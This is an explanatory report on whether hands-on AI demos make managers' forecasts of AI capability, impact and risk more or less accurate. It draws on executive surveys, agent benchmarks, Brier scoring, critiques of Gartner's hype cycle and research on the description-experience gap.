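# How hands-on demos shape managers' beliefs about AI capability and risk

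## What is the question, and what would count as an answer?

A hands-on demo of artificial intelligence (AI) is a short session in which a manager operates an AI system, usually on a prepared or simple task. Managers who attend one often have upcoming decisions about how much to spend on the tools, how many people to hire, and which risks to take seriously. Those decisions depend on forecasts, and the question is whether the session makes the forecasts more or less accurate.

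Business schools mostly assume that hands-on experience with AI helps managers. Burnham, in *What executives need to know about AI*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, lists six recommendations for leaders, and the first is to gain hands-on experience. The reasoning is that leaders who work through problems with an AI learn what it does well and badly, and so where their organisation could use it. *What effective AI leaders already know*, published by MIT Sloan in November 2026, went further and called for a deep understanding of how the technology works. Angelo (2026), in *Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof that tech CEOs are suffering from 'AI psychosis'* for Fortune, reports a warning from Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, that chief executives who play with AI see "the happy path results". Levie's remedy is to use AI far more. Both sides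 therefore agree that executives should try AI, but they disagree about whether a little experience can be worse than none.

The systems in question are increasingly AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps by themselves rather than only answering questions. An agent asked to compare three suppliers might search the company's files, fill in a spreadsheet, notice a missing price and draft an email asking for it. In late 2026 the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a public tracker from METR, a research group that tests AI models, summarises this ability as a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an agent completes half the time. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of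 tasks.

Agents' results are much less consistent on other kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index gives agents whole freelance projects, from architecture and video to data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. When the index launched, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 16.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5, the record in mid-2026, and newer models have followed. A manager could plausibly watch an agent do a day's programming and then fail at a floor plan, so whoever picks the task strongly influences the manager's impression.

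### Five kinds of exposure, four kinds of belief

"Trying AI" can mean very different amounts of contact. From the shallowest to the deepest:

- Reading, which includes news, vendors' figures and a colleague's account. The manager learns from description: somebody else states the results.
- A staged demo, where the presenter picks the task and the audience watches.
- A hands-on demo, where the manager operates the AI but the task is still usually a prepared or simple one.
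- An own-task trial, where the manager or the team uses the AI on real work and checks the result to the end.
- Months of regular use, across many tasks and probably more than one version of the model.

Further down the list, the manager sees more outcomes, and more of the tasks come from the work itself rather than from someone who wants the demo to go well. The step from a hands-on demo to an own-task trial probably matters more than the extra hours suggest, because the manager then encounters the checking, correcting and integrating needed to make an AI's output usable. According to MIT Sloan, developing an agent takes little time and validating its output takes much more. A hands-on demo can easily include all of the development and almost none of the validation.

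It is hard to say where the typical executive sits on this list. *Firm Data on AI*, a survey-based working paper, reports that more than two thirds of executives regularly use AI, but that their use averages only 1.5 hours a week, or under 80 hours a year. The average does not show whether they spend that time on substantive work or on tidying up emails.

The beliefs need separating too. "Expectations of AI" lumps together at least four things, which different facts settle at different times.

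| Belief | A question that would bring it out | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI can do now | Can this agent reconcile last month's accounts without an error? | Running it on those accounts |
| Capability forecast: what AI systems will be able to do by a given date | Will any agent complete half of the Remote Labor Index by December 2027? | The index on that date |
| Impact forecast: what AI will do to the organisation's output, costs or jobs by a given date | Will AI let us run purchasing with a third fewer people in three years? | The company's records in three years |
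| Risk estimate | How likely is an agent to leak customer data this year? | Incident records, slowly, because serious incidents are rare |

A demo gives direct evidence on only one of these, what the AI can do now, and only for tasks like the ones in the session. Beliefs about the rest are extrapolated, and they can become less accurate even as the belief about present ability improves. For example, a finance director who doubts that an agent can reconcile accounts at all might watch one do it in four minutes and correctly revise that belief. But if the director then concludes that the finance team can be halved by spring, the impact forecast may well have got worse, because it depends on how much of the team's week goes on chasing exceptions and answering auditors, which the demo didn't show.

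A failed demo can do similar damage in the other direction. The director correctly learns that today's agent cannot do the job, then concludes that agents won't be doing it next year either. But a single session doesn't show how fast agents are improving, and the record score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in under eight months.

Risk estimates have a different problem, which is small sample size. If an agent makes a serious mistake on one task in fifty, a manager who watches five tasks has a $0.98^5$, or about 90%, chance of seeing no serious mistakes.

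This also means that the business schools and Levie could both be right. Burnham's argument is mainly about finding out what AI can do well now. Levie's complaint is about impact, because it concerns the work that comes after the impressive result. The same demo could make a manager's beliefs about present ability more accurate and their beliefs about impact less accurate.

### What accuracy means

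Deciding between the two camps requires a way to score beliefs. The usual starting point is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated manager gives 70% to each of twenty predictions, about fourteen should come true. A single prediction can't show whether a manager is well calibrated. Calibration is also a weak standard by itself, because a manager can easily achieve it by always quoting the base rate (how often something happens across many comparable cases), without being able to tell a promising project from a hopeless one.

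The Brier score penalises that kind of vagueness as well as overconfidence. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25.

Suppose a manager makes two predictions before a demo and revises them afterward. The first is that by June an agent will draft standard supplier contracts to the lawyers' satisfaction. The manager gives this a 60% chance before the demo and 90% after it, and it comes true. The second is that by December the company will have cut a third of its purchasing jobs because of AI. The manager raises this from 20% to 70%, and it does not come true.

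Before: $\frac{(0.6-1)^2 + (0.2-0)^2}{2} = \frac{0.16 + 0.04}{2} = 0.10$

After: $\frac{(0.9-1)^2 + (0.7-0)^2}{2} = \frac{0.01 + 0.49}{2} = 0.25$

The manager's capability forecast improved, but the impact forecast got so much worse that the manager would have done equally well by answering 50% to both questions. A researcher who asked only about contracts would have called the demo a success.

Of course, two predictions prove very little, and it's worth seeing why. If an event's true chance is $q$ and the manager says $p$, the expected score is

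$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is the manager's error. The second depends only on how uncertain the event was to begin with, so skill can't remove it. A raw Brier score of, say, 0.18 therefore can't be judged good or bad by itself. It becomes informative when two groups answer the same questions over the same period, one with the demo and one without.

Even then, accuracy can mislead, and the problem seems especially serious for AI because predictions about it tend to be right or wrong together. In a year of unexpectedly fast progress, anything that made managers more enthusiastic will appear to have made them better forecasters, and in a slow year the same treatment will appear to have made them worse. A fair test therefore needs several kinds of questions, preferably ones that resolve in different years.

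Much research on AI and beliefs shows that a belief moved, but not whether it moved towards the truth. If the Remote Labor Index's figure of 16.1% is taken as the truth about the best agent at that time, the same demo could mislead one manager and help another, even if both left it guessing 40%. A manager who had guessed 5% beforehand would go from being off by about 11 points to about 24, while one who had guessed 60% would go from about 44 points to about 24. Researchers therefore need both the starting belief and the true figure to tell whether a demo made a manager's belief more accurate.

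Some laboratory studies check beliefs against the truth. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants received recommendations from an AI and then rated its accuracy from 0 to 100. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is the hidden rule that produces what people observe.) The study measured the gap between each rating and the AI's actual success rate. Participants in an information condition and participants without it gave nearly identical average ratings, 68.2 and 67.0. Comparing only these averages would miss that the information shifted beliefs about one type of recommendation and improved participants' recall or calibration.

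### The missing experiment

Direct evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigned managers to a demo of an AI agent or to no demo, recorded their forecasts about AI, and later scored those forecasts against what happened. Random assignment matters because managers who seek out demos are probably already more enthusiastic about AI. A search in December 2026 found no such study. One may still exist, but for now any confident claim that demos improve or worsen executives' forecasts of AI is extrapolation.

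In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) came closest to a direct test. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK, all with ChatGPT accounts, though only 30% used it weekly. Everyone did three short work tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a complex passage. The researchers encouraged 504 people, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. They then asked, among other things, how likely participants thought technology was to replace them in their jobs within five years.

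People who had used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial to themselves or in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want government limits on it. Perceived risk to their own jobs did not change on average, but one measure of it changed differently for women and men. The share of women who feared losing their job to someone with better technological skills was 13% without ChatGPT and 7% with it, while among men it was 8% and 10%.

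The study randomly assigned people to hands-on use, and their answers about jobs were a forecast of sorts. Haslberger and colleagues could not score those answers because the five-year period runs until 2028, so nobody knows yet whether the people who became more relaxed about AI were right to. The participants were also ordinary workers rather than managers, and they used a 2023 chatbot on tasks that a person could complete perfectly without it. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) reports the researchers' own caution that perceived job risk may rise as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely. The result is decent evidence that a brief session can warm people to AI without changing what they expect for themselves, but applying it to executives and agents takes a considerable leap.

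In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, then either consulted ChatGPT or talked to peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse. Those who talked to peers became more conservative, and their forecasts improved. The experiment doesn't show that hands-on AI use distorts judgement about AI, because participants used ChatGPT as an adviser on a share price. It is relevant here mainly because it shows that researchers can get a few hundred managers to make forecasts and then score them.

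Two other experiments studied suitable participants but did not isolate the effect of a hands-on demo. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* randomly assigned 2,000 managers in the United States and the UK to videos describing AI's effects, and measured what they intended to do. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, worked with 515 high-growth startups and tracked real business results. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, every firm received access to leading models and technical training, and a random group also received case studies of how other companies had reorganised around AI. That group found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times the revenue. Because both groups had access to the tools, the experiment cannot show what effect exposure had. It does suggest that other firms' experience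 gave these founders something that access and training had not, which is some evidence against the idea that trying the technology is enough.

The remaining evidence is more indirect. Surveys record what executives expect and how much they use AI, but heavy users differ from light users in many other ways. Experiments on judgement test individual steps in the process. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024), for instance, reports that people predicting an AI's success rely strongly on how hard a task seems for humans. This habit could affect what managers infer from a demo about tasks it didn't include. Accounts of demonstrations to policymakers involve senior people and real decisions but usually lack a comparison group.

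Laboratory studies of learning come closest to the demo itself. One important difference is that participants see the correct answers, whereas a manager reading a fluent market analysis during a demo usually has nothing to check it against. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants repeatedly stated how accurate they thought an AI was, saw its answer alongside the correct one, and then stated their belief again. The researchers supplied the correct answers because otherwise they could not have distinguished reactions to the AI's performance from uncertainty about the task.

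## What do executives expect of AI, and do their expectations follow a hype cycle?

A demo's effect on accuracy depends on the manager's starting belief, so it matters what executives already expect of AI. The best recent evidence comes from *Firm Data on AI*, which reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026.

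The sample is better than most. Online executive surveys that pay respondents can end up with mostly impostors. The US and UK panels recruited executives by telephone, confirmed their positions and paid them nothing. Central banks ran three of the four panels, which helped with recruitment.

### Little effect so far, more expected

About nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and about as many reported no effect on productivity, which the researchers defined as sales per employee. The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years. The researchers also put the same questions to about 3,000 US employees.

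| Average estimated effect of AI (%) | Productivity, past 3 years | Productivity, next 3 years | Jobs, past 3 years | Jobs, next 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All executives | +0.29 | +1.44 | 0.00 | −0.68 |
| US executives | +0.24 | +2.25 | −0.09 | −1.19 |
| UK executives | +0.29 | +1.86 | −0.14 | −1.36 |
| German executives | +0.24 | +0.87 | +0.07 | −0.06 |
| Australian executives | +0.49 | +0.92 | +0.32 | +0.05 |
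| US employees | +0.49 | +0.92 | +0.33 | +0.45 |

On average, executives expected a productivity gain about five times the one they had seen so far. But 60% expected no effect on productivity, and 63% expected none on jobs. The average gain therefore comes from a minority who expected quite a large one.

The survey makes it hard to tell how much that minority expects, because executives chose from five bands and the highest was "more than 5%". The researchers counted every answer in that band as 7.5%. About 12% of executives chose it for productivity, and if they actually expected 20%, the overall average would be about 2.9% rather than 1.4%. The survey is still good evidence of how many executives expect AI to change their firms.

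Some independent evidence also suggests that few jobs have been lost to AI so far. *Generative AI* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, cites another UK business survey in which only 4% of firms using AI had cut staff because of it.

US employees and executives use AI for almost the same time, about 1.8 and 1.7 hours a week, yet their job forecasts have opposite signs, so hours of use can't explain the difference. Executives decide how many people to hire and may know of plans that employees don't. Employees may see more clearly which parts of their jobs AI can't do, but they also have an obvious reason to hope that it won't reduce employment. Nobody will know which group forecast better until about the end of 2028.

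### Do executives who use AI more expect more from it?

Executives use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, but their use varies widely. In a typical working week, 28% don't use it at all, 41% use it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for more than five. Based on the researchers' midpoints for these bands, the 31% who use AI for more than an hour account for about 86% of all the hours. Most of the others probably use it for some drafting and searching, and have little chance to follow an agent's work through to a checked result.

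In the UK, where the researchers had asked the same questions in early 2025, use and expectations rose together. Executives' average use went from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year. Over about the same period, the productivity gain they expected rose from 1.5% to 1.9%, and the job losses they expected rose from 0.8% to 1.4%. Using AI may have raised their expectations, but the models also improved over that period, and the share of UK firms using AI rose from 61% to 71%, so executives had other reasons to expect more.

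A better test would compare individual executives at the same moment, but *Firm Data on AI* contains no such comparison. Its separate analyses of what predicts AI use and what predicts expectations among UK firms provide mixed, indirect evidence. Among firms similar in size, pay, industry and several other respects, executives at a firm whose directors are ten years younger on average typically use AI about 0.3 hours a week more and expect a productivity gain about 0.2 percentage points larger. Compared with executives at otherwise similar small firms, those at larger firms also expect bigger gains, but they use AI no more.

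Even a strong correlation between AI use and optimism about AI wouldn't show that use causes optimism. An executive who expects a lot from AI has more reason to use it. A company that buys licences for everyone and talks about AI at every meeting could raise both use and expectations without either affecting the other.

Comparing users with non-users can also mislead, because disappointed users quit. Suppose 100 executives try an agent, and 50 are impressed and keep using it while the other 50 are disappointed and stop. A survey a year later will find that users are far more optimistic than non-users, even if trying the agent did not change the group's average expectation. Researchers would still have to wait for the outcomes to learn which executives had forecast better.

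### Productivity gains that don't reach revenue

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, looked more closely at the effects executives already see. Working with Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, they surveyed 734 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers (CFOs), around the end of 2025 and measured productivity in two ways.

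The first was to ask directly how much AI had changed output per worker. The second was to ask how much AI had changed the company's revenue, and separately how much it had changed employment, and then to take the difference:

$$\Delta \ln(Y/L)^{AI} = \Delta \ln Y^{AI} - \Delta \ln L^{AI}$$

Here $Y$ is revenue, $L$ is the number of employees, and each term is roughly a percentage change due to AI. If a CFO believes AI raised revenue by 1% and cut staff by 1%, the implied gain in revenue per worker is about 2%.

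The direct answers were much higher than the implied gains. *Internet Appendix to "Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce"* (2026) gives an average reported gain of 1.8% for 2025 and an expected gain of 3.0% for 2026, compared with implied gains of 0.6% and 1.8%.

Both figures in this gap depend on what CFOs believe. The researchers calculated the implied gains from CFOs' own estimates of how much AI had changed revenue and employment. *CFOs believe AI is paying off. Researchers aren't so sure—yet* (Estrada, 2026), a Fortune article, instead describes those gains as calculated from actual revenue and employment data. A CFO who overestimates what AI did for revenue will inflate the implied figure too, so the lower figure isn't necessarily the true one.

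Baslandze and colleagues think the likely explanation is a delay between staff working faster and the company learning to sell more or better products. They compare AI with computers, which the economist Robert Solow said in 1987 could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Their best evidence is that the gains CFOs reported for 2025 closely match the implied gains for 2026 in all four groups of industries, which is consistent with a one-year lag. However, the 2026 figures were still forecasts, so the match shows that CFOs expected the financial gains to come a year later, but not whether they were right.

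The other explanation is that CFOs overestimate what AI has done. John Graham, one of the researchers, told Estrada, "It is possible that CFOs are just optimistic about all the potential", but he still attributes most of the gap to timing. A CFO could easily overestimate in good faith if they see reports arrive sooner but don't see the hours colleagues spend correcting them. METR has found that even software developers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work.

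Some of the gap might also arise because firms pass their savings on to customers through lower prices, so they produce more per worker without earning more per worker. The survey can't separate this explanation from delay or error. A later wave could test for delay by asking CFOs what AI did to revenue in 2026. If the implied gain were about 1.8%, the case for delay would be much stronger.

The gap matters for demos whichever explanation is right. A demo mostly shows how fast AI does a task, and CFOs already seem to rate that speed highly. They are less sure that faster work will bring more revenue.

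A demo is also unlikely to show the uses linked to the largest expected productivity gains. Among firms investing in AI, those that strongly wanted to improve their products expected an implied productivity gain in 2026 about 1.2 percentage points higher than similar firms that didn't. The difference was about 1.1 points for firms that strongly wanted to reach customers. Wanting to cut labour costs had no reliable link with productivity. In five minutes, a vendor can show an agent filling in invoices, but would find it hard to show a better product line.

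Of the firms that had not invested in AI in 2025, 42% cited immature technology as a reason and 33% cited uncertainty about what AI can do. A demo of a current agent could address these doubts, and executives at these firms might learn a lot from it, at least about what the agent can do now.

### How well do managers forecast in general?

Executives have a mixed record as forecasters. *Firm Data on AI* compares executives' past forecasts of their own firms' growth with what happened a year later. It describes those forecasts as accurate and cites this as a reason for confidence in the AI forecasts as well.

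Firms whose executives forecast faster growth usually did grow faster, but the forecasts exaggerated the differences between firms. The slope of the relationship between forecast and actual growth was about 0.49 for sales and 0.47 for employment, where unbiased forecasts would give a slope of 1. If one executive forecast sales growth of 15% and another forecast 5%, their firms' actual growth typically differed by about 5 percentage points rather than 10. The charts also average many firms into each dot, which hides how far individual executives missed.

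The CFO survey has a similar strength and weakness. For each year from 2022 to 2025, Baslandze and colleagues compared forecasts of revenue, prices, wages and costs with outcomes across 14 industries, and found that they matched closely. CFOs did miss the strong recovery in revenue in 2021. Averaging over an industry lets one CFO's excessive optimism cancel out another's pessimism. This works for studying the economy, but a demo influences one manager at a time, and no one else's errors offset that manager's.

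Individual executives do seem to have some sense of how uncertain their forecasts are. In *Surveying Business Uncertainty* (2022), Altig and colleagues analysed the Atlanta Fed's panel, in which executives give a range of possible outcomes and the probability of each. Executives who expressed more uncertainty about their own firm's growth later made larger forecast errors.

Executives can give forecast ranges that are far too narrow. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,000 forecasts of US stock market returns from financial executives over ten years. The executives gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual return, but only 36% of the ranges contained it. Executives who were overconfident about the market also tended to be overconfident about their own firms' prospects.

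A forecast of AI's impact falls between these two cases. Executives know their own firms far better than they know the stock market, but they have never seen this technology spread through a company. The horizon is also longer in the four-country survey, which asked about three years, whereas Baslandze and colleagues mostly limited their questions to the following year because companies struggle to forecast further ahead even in normal times. Impact forecasts seem likely to be less accurate and more overconfident than forecasts of next year's sales, though nobody has yet measured their accuracy or overconfidence.

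The current surveys can't measure overconfidence about AI, because executives pick one band without saying how sure they are. This would be easy to fix, since the Atlanta Fed's *Survey of Business Uncertainty* (2026) already covers expectations and uncertainty about sales and employment. If the same panel gave probabilities for AI's effects, researchers could eventually calculate Brier scores for hundreds of executives and compare those who had tried agents with those who hadn't.

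### Spending ahead of the returns

The four-country survey was due to be repeated twice a year from 2026, but a brief search in December 2026 found no later results. Other surveys from the second half of the year suggest that executives are still optimistic and have begun to worry about costs.

In September, *CFO Profit Optimism Reaches Record High, Despite Economic Issues* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported that CFOs were more optimistic than ever about profit growth and that AI was delivering returns. Four days later, *CFOs spending heavily on AI* (Cohn, 2026) described finance leaders who were confident about their businesses but in many cases worried about going over budget on AI. They might well struggle to stop an overrun. According to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey*, most organisations would need at least several business days to pause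 AI use if costs passed the approved limit.

Budgets are useful evidence of what executives expect because they are forecasts that can be checked within a year. Gross (2026), in *Enterprises keep betting on coding agents despite lackluster results*, reports a McKinsey finding that most enterprises are exceeding their AI budgets as they use more agents, particularly coding agents. Most of these firms therefore underestimated their costs.

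Companies' results have been weaker than their spending would suggest. Only a quarter of companies reported that AI tools had meaningfully sped up product development, and productivity fell at 30% of companies after teams began using agents. These two figures deserve some caution, because the data McKinsey gathered for its report, such as search queries, patents and demand for skills, measure interest in a technology better than they measure productivity.

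Continuing to spend isn't necessarily a mistake. A firm might accept poor returns this year to learn, or because it expects better agents next year. It might also fear its competitors. Two new entries reached the top five in Gartner (2026), a third-quarter survey of emerging business risks: miscalculating AI strategy, and losing ground to competitors because of AI. Executives who fear both could easily keep spending on AI despite their doubts about it.

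### The hype cycle

Many executives would recognise this mixture of enthusiasm and disappointing returns from the hype cycle, a curve that the research and advisory firm Gartner publishes every year for many groups of technologies. The horizontal axis is time and the vertical axis is expectations. A technology is supposed to pass through five stages:

1. **Innovation Trigger.** A breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking.
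2. **Peak of Inflated Expectations.** More people use the technology, but there is still more hype than proof that it delivers.
3. **Trough of Disillusionment.** The excitement fades as early adopters report poor performance and low returns.
4. **Slope of Enlightenment.** Users work out where the technology helps and where it doesn't.
5. **Plateau of Productivity.** The technology becomes an ordinary, useful part of business.

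Gartner presents the curve as a guide to timing that helps companies avoid adopting a technology too early, giving up on it too soon, adopting it too late or keeping it too long. That advice works only if the curve has some predictive value.

In August 2025, Gartner (2025) placed AI agents at the Peak of Inflated Expectations, citing "ambitious projections and speculative promises". Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* placed them at the peak again, on a separate chart for agents. Only 17% of organisations in Gartner's survey had deployed agents, but more than 60% expected to within two years.

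Agents improved greatly over roughly the same period, as measured by the Remote Labor Index. An expectation can only be "inflated" relative to what the technology can do, so a manager who thought in August 2025 that agents could handle a certain job might have been wrong then and right a year later, without changing their mind. The hype cycle doesn't plot capability separately, so it can't show whether expectations fell or the technology caught up with them.

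Steinert and Leifer made a related objection in *Scrutinizing Gartner's Hype Cycle Approach* (2010), arguing that the curve merges people's enthusiasm with the technology's maturity. They also found inconsistencies when they followed technologies from one year's chart to the next. Dedehayir and Steinert searched Gartner's records for technologies that had gone through the cycle. They reported in *The Hype Cycle Model* (2016) that the records didn't fit the model consistently, although they thought that peaks and disappointments were worth studying in other ways.

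Recent charts would be just as hard to test. BigDATAwire lists eight AI-related technologies, including generative AI, prompt engineering and reinforcement learning, that were on Gartner's 2024 hype cycle but not on the next one. Another on the list, a set of tools for managing AI's trust, risk and security, was at the peak of a different Gartner chart that same year. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, moved backward along the curve. A researcher testing the five stages would have to decide how to count technologies that disappear, appear on two charts or move backward.

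### Does the curve predict anything?

The executive surveys don't show expectations following the hype cycle. In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a speaker puts generative AI past its peak. Firms in the four-country survey most commonly used AI to generate text with language models, which is one kind of generative AI. Yet UK executives expected more from AI at the end of 2025 than at the start. These two readings, taken less than a year apart, show no sign of a trough but are too few to rule one out.

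The curve also seems to fit more often than it should, for two reasons. First, Gartner and journalists pay most attention to a technology when excitement about it is unusually high, so that excitement will tend to fall later whether or not disillusionment is a real stage. Second, people remember the internet companies that crashed and recovered better than the technologies that faded for good or spread with little attention.

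The hype cycle is also hard to disprove. Researchers could check Gartner's rough estimates of how many years each technology needs to become mainstream, but the stages have no fixed length, and the speaker says only that a technology "might" reach the plateau. The curve will appear to have been right if companies lose interest in agents in 2027, but if agents spread without any slump, a defender could reply that they moved through the trough quickly. On this evidence, the hype cycle is mainly a way of describing technologies afterwards. It may still be a useful reminder that widespread excitement is poor evidence of results, but a manager can't use it to decide whether to expect more or less from agents next year.

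Sociologists explain the effects of hype more convincingly. Borup and colleagues argued in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006) that expectations help shape a technology's future as well as describe it. Promises attract money, attention and allies, and give people a reason to act before the evidence is in. A promise can therefore be useful to the people making it even if it turns out to be exaggerated.

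The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, while any effect on the economy as a whole remains unclear. The researchers examined 490,000 calls, according to Lichtenberg's Fortune article *Fed study* (2026). What executives say on these calls is weaker evidence of their beliefs than their answers to an unpaid central bank survey, because the calls are partly a sales pitch to investors.

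Forecasts can work as promises too. Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of business applications would include task-specific AI agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. In the same press release, it warned software executives that they had three to six months to set a strategy for agents or risk falling behind. If enough of them followed that advice, the forecast would have helped bring about the growth it predicted.

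Enthusiasm is better at making forecasts of AI adoption come true than forecasts of its impact. Enough of it can put an agent in every application, because companies decide for themselves what to install, but it can't make the agent's work correct or turn saved hours into revenue. In a period of hype, forecasts of how widely firms will use AI may therefore prove accurate while forecasts of what they will gain from it prove wrong. A manager who sees the adoption forecasts keep coming true could then put too much trust in the forecasts of gains.

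Gartner's forecasts with deadlines are more useful than its hype cycle curve, because anyone can check them. In October, Gartner (2026) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or weak risk controls. Gartner gave no probability, so no one can calculate a Brier score for the forecast. But a manager could write down a probability for it before and after a demo, and find out at the end of 2027 which was closer.

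## How does learning from experience differ from learning from a description?

A manager who reads that an AI agent completes 80% of tasks of a given type has learned its odds of success from a description. A demo adds a little experience, in which the manager sees outcomes one at a time and forms an impression of the odds.

Psychologists have compared these two ways of learning for more than twenty years, mostly using gambles for small sums of money. People often choose differently between the same gambles depending on whether they learned the odds from a description or from experience. Researchers call this difference the description-experience gap.

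### The same gambles, different choices

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel a series of choices between two options. Half of the students read the odds on a screen, such as an 80% chance of winning 4 points (and otherwise nothing) versus 3 points for sure.

The other half saw two buttons and no odds. Each press drew one outcome at random from that button's option. Draws were free, and students could press either button as often as they liked before deciding. They then picked an option and played it for real money, at 2 cents a point.

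The gamble in this example is worth $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$ points on average, slightly more than the sure 3. Only 36% of the students who read the odds took it, compared with 88% of those who had sampled. The gap also appeared in the other choices between a gamble and a sure thing:

| Gamble | Alternative | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 points | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
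| 10% chance of winning 32 points | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 points | Lose 3 for sure | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 points | Lose 3 for sure | 36% | 72% |

Only 25 students in each group faced each choice, so the percentages are rough. But in all four rows, the students who sampled chose as if they gave the rarer outcome less weight than the students who read about it did. The last row sets a small certain loss against an occasional large one, which is a bit like deciding whether to pay somebody to check an agent's work. Most of the students who sampled risked the large loss.

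Later experiments found a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The share of people choosing an option differed between the two ways of learning by an average of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured it, compared with 36 points in the 2004 experiment.

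The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain and about 7.5 when both were risky. With a certain option, the gap grew as the rare outcome became rarer. A manager choosing between a familiar process and a new agent is probably somewhere between these two cases, because the familiar process sometimes fails, but the manager knows roughly how often.

### Why the gap appears

The largest cause is that people don't sample much. When they could stop whenever they liked, they typically drew about 20 outcomes across the two options, and in more than a third of choices they missed at least one possible outcome, usually the rare one.

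The outcomes people happened to see strongly affected their choices. One gamble in the 2004 experiment carried a 10% chance of losing 32 points. All twelve students who saw that loss less than 10% of the time took the gamble, compared with six of the thirteen who saw it at least that often.

Small samples also exaggerate the difference between options. Wulff and colleagues found that the average payoffs people had seen from the two options typically differed by about 40%, while the true averages in the described gambles differed by about 19%. A manager who gives two agents three tasks each could easily conclude that one is clearly better when they are about equally good.

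People used their samples sensibly. They picked the option with the higher average payoff in their own sample 66% of the time if they had seen every possible outcome, and 89% of the time if they had missed one. People who read the odds picked the option with the higher true average only 55% of the time. Those who had missed an outcome chose most consistently, probably because a sample with an outcome missing makes the choice look simple. If demos work the same way, the main problem is what managers get to see, and urging them to think harder about it won't help much.

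A second proposed cause is recency, the tendency to give more weight to the outcomes seen last. In the 2004 experiment, the later half of a student's draws predicted 75% of choices and the earlier half only 59%. Other researchers often failed to find the effect, possibly because it depends on who decides when to stop drawing. In the meta-analysis, recency appeared when people decided for themselves, but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws.

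That makes fading memory an unlikely explanation, because people with a fixed number of draws usually had more to remember. People who could choose when to stop may instead have done so soon after seeing an outcome that decided the matter for them, so that outcome would tend to come near the end. Wulff and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but not settled.

Some critics argued that bad luck in sampling fully explains the gap between choices based on experience and choices based on description. According to Barron and Ursino's *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013), Fox and Hadar suggested that people who take small samples often see a rare event less than its odds imply, so they are in effect choosing between different gambles than people who read the odds. If so, the gap should disappear once the samples are representative.

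People choose differently when they learn the odds from experience than when they read a description, even when sampling error is small. Wulff and colleagues found this gap in 3,681 choices where the frequencies people saw were within a tenth of the true odds. In experiments designed to reduce or remove sampling error, for example by requiring 100 draws, the gap averaged 14.8 points and ranged from 3.5 to 26.1.

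Nobody has fully explained this remaining gap. One possible explanation is that people who sample give rare events too little weight even when they have seen them as often as the odds predict, but 12 analyses found too little weight and 14 found too much. A simpler explanation is that people who sample may just average what they saw, while people who read the odds give rare events too much weight. Some of the gap would then come from errors made by people who read the odds. The experiments show that experience and description lead to different choices, but not that experience leads to worse ones.

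### Having both

Managers have usually read something about AI before a demo, so they have evidence from both description and experience. Experience can quickly outweigh a stated probability. When people choose repeatedly between losing 1 point for sure and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, most start by accepting the sure loss, but they tend to switch to the gamble after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds.

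Both options lose 1 point on average, so switching isn't a mistake in itself. But five rounds are far too few to show how often a 1-in-20 loss happens, and these people could see the odds. A few successful tasks might just as easily sway a manager who knows an agent's published error rate.

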